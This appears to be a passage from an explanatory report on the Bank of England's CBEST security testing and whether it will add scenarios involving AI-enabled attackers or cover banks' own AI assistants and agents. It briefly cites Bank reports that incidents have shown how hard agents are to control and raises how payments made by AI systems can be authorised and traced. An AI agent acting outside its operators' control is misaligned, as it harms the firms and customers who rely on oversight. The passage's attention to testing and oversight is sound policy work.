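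It has been less clear whether this will change CBEST. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in April that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in various kinds of cyber and operational testing. Breeden added that an industry taskforce had already published two scenarios about attackers who use AI, which firms can use in their own tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July repeated the plan, but it mentions CBEST only in a separate list of existing tools. The trade body UK Finance (2026) wrote in its summary of the report that the Bank was considering AI scenarios in testing "including CBEST and STAR-FS". (STAR-FS is a similar scheme, introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms.) UK Finance's reading was reasonable, though it went further than the Bank's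 wording.

By late November, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) had reported that the Bank was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. The Bank will also include an advanced-AI scenario in its 2027 operational stress test, which examines how firms would restore disrupted services. A separate exercise in December was to look at how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

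All of these plans concern attacks or disruption involving advanced AI, but none commits CBEST testers to attacking a bank's own assistants and agents. The Bank of England is clearly aware of the risk. In its July report, it asks how anyone will authorise and trace payments made by AI systems, and its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard agents are to control. As in the European tests, an agent could still come into scope through the service it supports.

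Future CBEST reviews would be more useful if they included figures on how defenders performed. With only 13 assessments, exact detection times might identify a bank. But the regulators could publish in how many tests defenders raised the alarm before the testers reached their goal, and in how many they then removed the testers. They could also state how many tests included an AI system, even if none did.
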